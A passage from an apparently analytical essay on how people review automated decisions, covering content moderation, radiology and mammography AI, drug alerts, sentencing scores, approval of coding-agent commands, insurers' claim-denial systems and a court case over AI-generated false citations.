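| Who controls the rules | A policy group of full-time employees, which keeps the detailed rules secret | The moderators apply their community's rules and configure Automod themselves |
| Who feels the effect of a mistake | Strangers on a worldwide platform | Members of a community that the moderator also uses |
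| How they can deal with a faulty tool | Ask the company's engineers to change it | Change its settings |
| What they receive | An hourly wage on a one-year contract | No pay |

The third row may matter most for human review. Roberts notes that MegaTech's engineers adjusted the tools in response to moderators' comments, but Max complained that the tools were years out of date because his team couldn't get enough of the engineers' time. A volunteer who restores the same kind of post ten times has a good reason to rewrite the filter, and the authority to do it. A contractor who can't change the filter will keep seeing its mistakes but has less reason to study them.

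This fits activity theory's first prediction, about similar tools in different workplaces. It is also hard to explain with a narrow economic account, since nobody rewards the unpaid moderators for this work. An economist could answer that volunteers choose communities they care about, so errors matter more to them. Human factors researchers could point out that complaints keep reminding volunteers that Automod makes mistakes, just as doctors' answers on the phone reminded the nurses at Duke that their own tool did.

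We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. Pay, workload and the kind of content all differ, and so do the people, since volunteers who dislike moderating can stop. Automod's simple patterns are also easier to understand and change than a neural network. A fairer test would give some paid moderators responsibility for a single community and control over its filter, and leave others in the general queue with the same pay and number of posts. If the groups differed only in these two ways and the first group caught more of the filter's errors, activity theory would have much better support.

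### What language models leave for people

Automation now handles most removals on some platforms. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. The other 3% would be about 5.6 million videos, or some 60,000 a day. Like an agreement rate, the 97% figure doesn't measure how many removals were correct or how many harmful videos stayed up. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss. In August 2025, the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

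Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is giving large language models work that human reviewers used to do. AI was doing half of its content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta reportedly aims to hand over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). That target is a share of the work on those formats, not a share of staff as Hutchinson's headline suggests.

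Meta (2026) promised that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against account closures and reports to the police. Experts would also design, train and evaluate the AI systems. Meta wants the systems to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare reviewers some of what Max was glad not to watch. It also plans to rely less on outside contractors, so many of these reviewers may lose their jobs.

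Two years ago, accuracy was a strong argument for keeping human reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* compared how well professionals and AI models judged whether videos were suitable for advertisers.

The professionals were more accurate than every model in that 2025 study, with an overall score of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But one model was nearly as good at finding videos of death, injury and war, catching 95% of them against the reviewers' 96%. Those models are now old, and in November 2026 Meta stated that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

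Meta employees gave a less positive account to the *Guardian*, which Harrison Dupré cites. They said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly removed posts. Some of the remaining teams had half their former staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true, because a system can outperform people on average and still do worse in some languages, and its mistakes will last longer if fewer people hear appeals. Meta also did not specify in its statement who had decided what counted as a mistake, which matters here for the same reason as it does in an auditor's score.

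Researchers are working on how to choose which cases people review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate, from a language model's output, when its decision is likely to be wrong, and sends those cases to a person. This method balanced accuracy and cost better than existing measures of the model's uncertainty.

Suppose a language model judges 1,000 posts and gets 40 wrong. It sends the 100 most doubtful to a moderator, including 25 of the errors. If she catches 90% of those 25, about 22 or 23, the company still catches only about 56% of all the errors, because the other 15 never reach her. An audit of her decisions alone would show the 90% rate but miss those 15 errors.

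Her job would still be more worthwhile than checking every output. A quarter of the outputs in her queue would be wrong, instead of 4%, and she would be less likely to miss errors once they were no longer so rare. By the economist's formula, a six-minute check would be worthwhile if the average error did more harm than 27 minutes of her time is worth, compared with 167 minutes before. But every case would be hard. If her employer kept a quota set when most posts were easy, she would have to rush the decisions that the company had kept for human judgment.

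Language models can also help with the hard cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews systems that point moderators to the relevant rule or supply reasons for a decision. It also suggests that software could flag vague reasoning in a moderator's written decision, as similar tools do in academic peer review, which might make her reconsider. But if the same model recommends a decision and then flags problems with her reasons for rejecting it, she has to defend those reasons every time she disagrees, while agreeing takes no extra effort.

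Volunteers could prompt a language model with their community's rules and use it as a more capable Automod. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this can't replace human moderation, because AI is only backward-looking, while communities need deliberation, appeals and people who interpret their values. The argument is weaker for applying rules than for making them, since a model can follow a rule that moderators have just written. But moderators may learn that they need a new rule by dealing with posts that the old ones don't fit. If the model settles those posts without showing them to anyone, the volunteers will have less work but will also know less about how their rules work in practice.

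## Records from systems in daily use

An observer in a hospital can follow a few dozen people, but the software those people use may log every decision for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses the records of a large American health system to follow 389 radiologists through 117,063 CT scans between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered every scan because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. This condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients but fewer than 10% of those treated appropriately.

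Eight sites introduced an AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. The tool labels each scan positive or negative. It moves positive scans to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious spot.

The records include the tool's result for 53,880 scans. Radiologists agreed with it on 96.7% of them, mostly because neither found a clot. They agreed with about 97% of its negative findings but only 84% of its positive ones. About 15% of the clots they diagnosed were ones the tool had not flagged, so they weren't simply copying it. They rejected about 30% of its positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off.

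### Learning or growing deference

The radiologists may have learned from experience that the tool was usually right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Either change could produce the same log.

| | If the radiologists learned | If they became more deferential |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 880 | 700 |
| Flags that are wrong | 120 | 300 |
| Rejected in the first year | 300 (all 120 wrong flags and 180 real clots) | 300 (all the wrong flags) |
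| Rejected in the second year | 120 (all the wrong flags) | 120 (fewer than half of the wrong flags) |
| Effect of the change | 180 more patients are treated for a clot they have | 180 more patients are treated for a clot they don't have |

In the first case, the catch rate for false alarms stays at 100% and the radiologists miss fewer clots. In the second, the catch rate falls to 40% and 180 people take blood thinners they don't need, which can cause bleeding. The truth could also be a mixture of the two.

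To choose between them, we would need to know how often the tool's flags were right, but no independent panel re-read the scans in the study. Published averages for similar tools don't help much, because a tool with average accuracy would flag about 21% of scans if 10% of patients had a clot, and this one flagged fewer than 11%.

Both explanations also imply that radiologists should have diagnosed more clots. Accepting another 18 of every 100 positive findings would raise the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by nearly two percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in that share, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a two-point rise could be hard to see. Alternatively, the flags may have changed, with more of them falling on clots that the radiologists would have found anyway. According to the paper, the tool's core functions were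 consistent, but new sites kept joining during the first three years, which changed the mix of patients and staff.

If radiologists were generally becoming more deferential to the tool, they should also have diagnosed fewer clots on scans it labelled negative. The average rate of these diagnoses stayed at 2% to 3% throughout, which is evidence against general deference, but the median radiologist's rate fell steadily.

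The researchers do not settle the question, and they add a third possibility, that hospitals' worries about missed diagnoses and liability encouraged radiologists to agree. The fall also fits Leont'ev's idea that a deliberate check can become an automatic operation, but so far nothing in the records supports that idea over ordinary learning.

### What the second scans can tell us

A later scan might show whether the tool or the radiologist was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages in the paper correspond to only 26 patients for whom the radiologist had rejected a positive finding from the tool. On the second scan, the tool and the radiologist agreed that eight of these patients had a clot and 17 did not. Radiologists may have missed some of the eight clots on the first scan, but others may have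 formed between scans.

In another 48 patients, the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the tool hadn't flagged. In 26 of them (54%), neither the radiologist nor the tool detected a clot on the second scan. Treatment may have cleared the clot, so this doesn't show that the radiologist had been wrong. Even when both had detected a clot on the first scan, both detected one again in only 36% of second scans.

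If the radiologists had learned, few of the flags they rejected in later years should have been real clots. If they had become more deferential, more of the flags they accepted should have been false alarms. But 26 patients are too few to divide by year, and they are not a fair sample of the disagreements, since doctors usually order another scan because something still worries them. A patient whose clot the radiologist wrongly dismissed might also have died or gone to another hospital before a second scan.

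### More scans per radiologist

Radiologists read an average of 5.3 of these scans a month before the tool arrived and 10.4 afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the tool may have made the work more efficient, but they also mention staffing changes and a general rise in scanning. Moving urgent scans up the queue can't explain much of the increase, because the typical radiologist had already opened the scan in 99.7% of cases before the alert arrived.

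The study doesn't show whether radiologists examined each scan less closely. The average time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours, but this includes the wait for the scan, so it would hardly change if a radiologist looked for three minutes instead of six. The study also can't show whether overload leads to rubber-stamping, because ten scans a month is only about one every three days, and the records leave out the rest of the radiologists' work.

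Mortality within a year of the first scan was 11.7% before the tool's introduction and 11.8% after. Mortality within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance alone would explain. However, the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. The tool may have had no effect on deaths, or other changes may have hidden a benefit or a harm. The researchers plan to use the tool's staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate its effects more reliably.

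### The same agreement rate for different reasons

Radiologists varied widely in how often they rejected the tool's positive findings. At first, a radiologist at the 95th percentile for disagreement rejected about 65% of them. That rate fell to 30% by the second year but rose to about 50% by the fifth. The median rate fell from around 20% to zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to more independent judgment. Activity theory would predict such a return if they had discovered errors in the meantime, but the study doesn't record what they discovered.

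Some of the spread must come from small samples. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans with an AI result read 300 between them, or about seven each. At the tool's usual rate of positive findings, they would have seen fewer than one each on average. A radiologist who sees two positive findings and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%, whatever her attitude to AI.

Female radiologists rejected 12% of positive findings and male radiologists 18%. Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists rejected 15.4% at night and 18.5% during the day, a gap that could be due to chance. If tiredness or thin staffing at night made them more deferential, the effect was too small for this study to detect.

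The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the key image in an alert before signing the report. The researchers used this frequency to divide 153 radiologists into four groups.

| Share of alerts that the radiologists pointed at | Agreement with positive findings |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Agreement was highest with moderate engagement. The researchers suggest that the least engaged group bypassed the alerts and relied on its own reading, while the most engaged group examined the evidence and found reasons to reject it. If they are right, the two groups reached the same 81% agreement for different reasons, one by not using the tool and the other by reviewing its output carefully. They call moderate engagement a possible "sweet spot", but the study did not measure accuracy, so the group with 91% agreement might have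 used the tool best or simply deferred to it most. Pointing is also a crude sign of attention, since a radiologist can notice the orange alert and then study the scan without touching the preview.

### When only the AI flags a cancer

In a Swedish trial of breast screening, the AI tool and two radiologists each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. According to Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, the screening took place between April 2021 and June 2022. The results below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

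| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists recalled 86 of the 1,886 women flagged by AI alone, and 19 of the 86 had cancer. They recalled 263 of the 1,858 women flagged by a single radiologist, and nine of the 263 had cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a 55-year-old woman whose mammogram was flagged by the AI but who was not recalled by two radiologists. Doctors later diagnosed an invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node.

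Karin Dembrower, who led the study, and her colleagues think that radiologists may rely less on AI than on each other, which could reduce the benefit of AI in screening. But they acknowledge that the signs flagged only by AI may have been subtler, which could have given radiologists good reason to hesitate. The 22% cancer rate among the women recalled doesn't show whether the radiologists were too cautious about trusting the AI. If they recalled only the most suspicious of its cases, we would expect a high rate among those women and a lower one among the 1,800 they didn't recall. The most important evidence is how many of those 1,800 developed cancer before their next screening, which the researchers planned to analyse later.

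Radiologists in Germany were more willing than those in Sweden to act on AI warnings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a "safety net" that warns radiologists when they have judged a mammogram normal but the AI finds it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this warning in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 24% of all the warnings led to a recall, compared with 4.6% of the Swedish flags.

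The German warnings were also much rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of examinations, while the Swedish tool was alone in flagging 3.4%. Part of the difference in recall may therefore come from the programmes' different thresholds. Radiologists who seem to distrust AI in one programme might accept more of its findings if it flagged only the most suspicious cases.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

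Hospitals have much longer experience with simpler warnings from prescribing software, which usually follows fixed rules to alert doctors to problems such as a dangerous combination of drugs. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found that clinicians overrode about 80% of alerts about drug combinations. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%, even after adjustments that had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

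An override rate has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because it doesn't show how many warnings deserved attention. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of alerts that clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

A patient's history can make it sensible to override an alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but 57% in rheumatology and only 4% in emergency medicine. This gap may reflect patients' histories more than doctors' attitudes, because doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before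 and about 4% of the others. Rheumatologists probably see many patients who have taken these painkillers for years, and may reasonably conclude that these patients tolerate them.

The rule attached to an alert also affects whether a prescription goes through. In the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. Some of the difference may reflect how serious the problems were. But the researchers note that prescriptions for an inappropriate purpose were more likely to go through because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders. Activity theory would predict this effect from a change of rule, but so would economics, since a mandatory alert is harder to dismiss.

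### Judges with the same score

Virginia uses a points score to identify drug and property offenders who might not need to go to prison. If the score is low, the form recommends an alternative such as probation, treatment or a shorter stay in a local jail. The judge decides whether to follow it. In the 2016 fiscal year, judges gave alternatives to 42% of low-scoring offenders and 23% of high-scoring ones. The difference between individual judges was much larger, with one giving alternatives to 7% of low-scoring offenders and another to 85%.

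Researchers surveyed Virginia's 161 circuit court judges, and 85 replied. Some rejected the whole idea, including one who compared the forms to consulting psychics, but eight in ten thought that the risk of reoffending should influence these sentences. Seven in ten said that their area had too few alternatives, such as drug treatment, and one reported a wait of thirteen weeks for a first mental health interview. Sentencing data supported their complaint, since judges used non-jail alternatives more often where more treatment was available. A judge who sends a low-scoring offender to prison may therefore accept the score but have no suitable programme to send him to, and the decision would still appear in the records as a disagreement with the tool.

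This is good evidence for looking beyond the individual reviewer, as activity theory recommends. The instrument identifies people who could avoid prison, but judges can only send them elsewhere if other services have room, and more training in how to read the score would not create treatment places.

Megan Stevenson analysed more than 1.5 million Kentucky criminal cases from 2009 to 2016. After a 2011 law required courts to use risk assessment before trial, the share of defendants judges released rose sharply but soon began to fall. The same thing happened after the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment instrument, in 2013. By 2015, judges were releasing a smaller share of defendants than before the 2011 law.

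Release rates don't directly measure how often judges agreed with the tool, and the mix of cases may have changed. Still, Kentucky's judges seem to have followed their tool less over time, while the radiologists followed theirs more. If repetition alone made people defer to software, both groups should have become more deferential.

Engeström's idea that an older form of work can resist a new one and keep it subordinate would fit the Kentucky case well. An economist could instead explain the case by fear of blame, since releasing the wrong person is politically riskier for a judge than jailing the wrong one, as in the courts Esthappan studied. For a radiologist, ignoring a correct alert may be riskier than following a wrong one.

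### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives figures on how people handle these requests. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing most of the approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

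Users approve 97% of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

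About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more requests. The later rate is barely higher than the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject anyway. Activity theory and research on attention both predict such a decline. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. If the command appeared at a fixed time, the testers who clicked fastest would have handled the most requests before seeing it, and their haste might explain some of the difference. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files the command could destroy.

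Users rejected plans much more often than commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when the check is a task in itself, rather than a step towards finishing something else. A developer reads a plan to decide what to build, but a request to run a command interrupts work she has already started. However, the plans may have been wrong more often than the commands, or developers may have rejected them as a normal way of asking for changes. Anthropic did not plant errors in the plans, so we don't know whether people were better at catching errors there than in commands.

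Many users have arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Users who choose these settings are resolving a conflict between reviewing every step and getting on with the work, which fits activity theory's third prediction. They aren't breaking the software's rules, since the software offers these settings.

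### Missing reasons

Organisations often ask people to explain why they override a system, but the answers can be uninformative. Phrases such as "Will monitor" were among the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding drug alerts, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found them of little help in understanding alert fatigue. Kentucky's judges had to give written reasons for setting cash bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, and some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". Two thirds of the Virginia judges who answered the survey opposed a rule requiring them to explain why they had refused a low-scoring offender an alternative sentence. Several said it would take too much time.

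The records can also be incomplete. The Virginia data had no risk form for about 1,000 eligible offenders. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. When the researchers checked the records of 65 overrides by hand, only 88% matched, because some alerts were missing from the patient's chart.

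Researchers can sometimes judge a decision without relying on the reason someone typed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of drugs that patients had already received to find allergy alerts that were probably false. The health system with the lung-clot tool could similarly have independent radiologists re-read a random sample of the positive findings that its staff accepted each year. If the share of false alarms in the sample had grown while the tool stayed the same, the more likely explanation would be that staff were deferring to the tool more.

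Even that would not explain why the radiologists had become more deferential. Researchers can see from a log that decisions drift over time or differ between colleagues, but a radiologist who accepts a finding because she has examined it leaves the same entry as one who accepts it because she is tired, busy or afraid of a lawsuit. Most systems prompt for a reason only when someone disagrees. To find out why people agree, researchers would have to watch and interview them during the period the log covers.

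## Case reports of review that existed only on paper

Lawsuits and investigative journalism can reveal some of the reasons for reviewers' decisions that aren't recorded in logs. Judges can order a company to hand over its pay rules and require people to explain under oath why they approved something, and former employees can show reporters internal documents. But litigants argue for their own side and reporters look for wrongdoing, so it matters who made each claim and whether a court has accepted it.

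### Cigna's batch denials

In autumn 2021 a $350 blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for the test, calling it not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, signed the denial letter. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, she denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

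PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares claims with the list and marks the mismatches for denial. Former employees said that medical directors then signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reading every claim in full, at the six minutes allowed in the 160-case example, would have taken 30,000 hours, or nearly 90 doctors working full time for those two months.

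Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told the reporters that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before PxDx, a nurse typically screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, and processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so it was cheaper to pay for them until batch signing removed most of the cost of a denial.

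In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Staff estimated that adding the test to the list would let the company deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, so Cigna added it. If the former employees described the system correctly, nobody read the files after the change either, but some patients then had to pay for the test.

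Cigna still needed doctors to sign because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former executive who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that medical directors would struggle to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software". The regulator was responding to the reporters' description and had not investigated whether it was true.

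Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. ProPublica did not report a quota or a penalty for slow doctors, so we can't tell whether the scorecards made anyone hurry. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed, that would have taken about 40 hours, so she would have run out of time only if she had tried to read the files.

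Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the medical records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The failed first appeal suggests that giving a doctor the records is not always enough to get a mistaken denial reversed.

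Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't keep anyone from getting care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

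Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their complaint repeats the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds, but these remain allegations. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that PxDx had not been involved in the denials of three of the six plaintiffs, one of the few facts the court has settled. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Half of the plaintiffs were apparently mistaken about how Cigna had reviewed their claims, which suggests that patients can learn little about a review from its result.

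The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but gave the plaintiffs permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained. The two sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs apply for class-action status by 29 October 2026. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, so the court had yet to decide whether signing in batches counted as a review.

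### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that uses the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny care.

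UnitedHealth denies this. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients already in a facility. A coordinator may approve further coverage but not deny it. If she can't establish that the patient still needs the care, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decides without relying on nH Predict. According to the memorandum, the tool helps families and staff plan for the patient's discharge and helps the coordinator choose the date of the next review.

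Even if this is accurate, the tool may have some influence on coverage, since predicting a short stay could bring forward the review at which coverage might end. But that would not make the doctor's review a formality. To find out whether it was, we would need to know how many cases each doctor received, how long they spent on each, and whether their employer rewarded them for ending stays on the predicted date.

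Some of that evidence may emerge, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors, along with documents from the company's internal AI Review Board. The court made no finding about quotas and deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

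The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Both were introduced in the same month, so naviHealth's staff and procedures could explain the rise just as well as the software.

An earlier ruling dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for their insurance because the promised review was part of what they were buying. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply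 for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

### Lacey v. State Farm

The facts of *Lacey v. State Farm* are much less disputed, because the lawyers admitted what had happened. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, which refused to disclose some internal documents. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as "special master" to settle such disagreements. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for a further brief.

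Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. A partner at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he sent the K&L Gates lawyers an outline of the argument to work from. He had researched it partly with AI tools, including the legal product CoCounsel and Google's Gemini, but did not tell them. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the draft, and the Ellis George partner signed the final brief.

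About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real cases were invented. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published the lawyers' sworn statements with the special master's order. The statements show what each lawyer assumed at each hand-over.

| April 2025 | Hand-over | What the lawyers assumed |
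|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | The Ellis George partner emails his outline to a partner and the associate at K&L Gates | He expects whoever drafts the brief to check the citations. They believe his citations are accurate, and the associate thinks someone has already checked them. |
| 11–12 | The associate sends his draft to Ellis George and copies in his own partner | The associate has verified the cases he found himself, but not those from the outline. His partner comments on the argument without checking citations. |
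| 13 | Ellis George takes over finalising and filing the brief | The K&L Gates partner presumes that this includes a citation check. The Ellis George partner assumes that someone has done one. |
| 14 | After a query from the special master, the Ellis George partner sends replacements for two citations | The associate checks only the replacements. His partner is confident that the problem is limited to those two. |

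The special master had looked up several of the cases because they seemed to support Lacey's position strongly. He couldn't find one of them, and another didn't contain the passage quoted from it. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. on 14 April, and at about 6 p.m. they filed a corrected brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The associate said the two references had been "inadvertently included". Nobody mentioned AI until the special master ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

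He called the affair "a collective debacle" and found that the lawyers' conduct, taken together, was "tantamount to bad faith". He struck out the briefs, refused Lacey's request for the documents, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100, but imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer. He wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order.

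K&L Gates's AI policy blocked its lawyers' access to AI tools unless they had completed specific training, and neither of the two lawyers on this brief had access. The policy kept them from generating false citations themselves, but it did not protect against false citations emailed by another firm.

### Carelessness, incentives or the organisation of the work

Former Cigna employees describe a procedure in which doctors signed denials without reading them. Several medical directors each denied tens of thousands of claims in two months, and the system's developer said that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. The doctors didn't need a workaround to skip the review, because the procedure already worked that way, so individual carelessness is a poor explanation.

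Incentives explain the lack of review well. Under the cost-of-checking condition, it makes no sense to spend a few hundred dollars reviewing a bill for the same amount. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could expect few complaints. Meyer and Rowan's theory that organizations keep some procedures for show would explain why the signature remained after the examinations stopped.

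Activity theory also fits this case, since the doctor's signature has use value if it stops wrongful denials and exchange value because it lets the insurer refuse payment. But this adds little to the economic explanation. The theory would also lead us to look for conflict in the doctors' own experience. Two former Cigna doctors called the system unfair to patients, and one found it "very frustrating", but their comments are weak evidence about the other doctors who signed.

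Carelessness explains more in *Lacey*. The Ellis George partner knew the California State Bar's guidance on AI and his duty to double-check his sources. The associate accepted that he should have checked the citations from the outline. Lack of time does not fully excuse them, because all three lawyers checked the whole brief within three days once the special master demanded an explanation. At five minutes a citation, the job would take one person just over two hours. A defence lawyer was more careful in an earlier case that the special master cited, *United States v. Cohen* (2024). She told the court that she had been unable to verify citations in a colleague's brief.

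The three lapses in *Lacey* coincided because each lawyer relied on someone else to have checked the citations or to check them later, so adding a fourth lawyer with the same expectation would not have helped. Carelessness doesn't explain the coincidence. If each lawyer independently forgot to check the citations in one brief out of ten, all three would forget in only one brief out of 1,000.

Economic incentives can also explain this. One good check protects everyone, so each person is tempted to leave it to the others. A lawyer who trusts a colleague's research will also think an error unlikely and see little reason to spend time on a second check. Incentives explain the afternoon of 14 April less well. The K&L Gates partner later wrote that it was obvious by then that "whatever cite check had been performed had issues". Further errors were now clearly more likely, and being caught again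 would be worse, yet the lawyers corrected only the two citations they had been asked about. Leont'ev's account, in which people become conscious of a routine when it fails, fits only partly, because the lawyers turned their attention to those two citations and left the rest of the routine unchanged.

Activity theory is more useful for explaining why the lawyers' trust was misplaced. When a senior lawyer put a case in an outline, his colleagues could once reasonably infer that he had at least looked it up. AI tools can supply a citation that nobody has looked up, but the two firms went on dividing the work as if that inference still held. In Engeström's terms, the division of labour had not changed to suit the new instruments. The concept of contradiction adds less, because the lawyers could have checked the citations and still met the deadline. One could reach much the same diagnosis without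 activity theory by asking whose job it was to check the citations.

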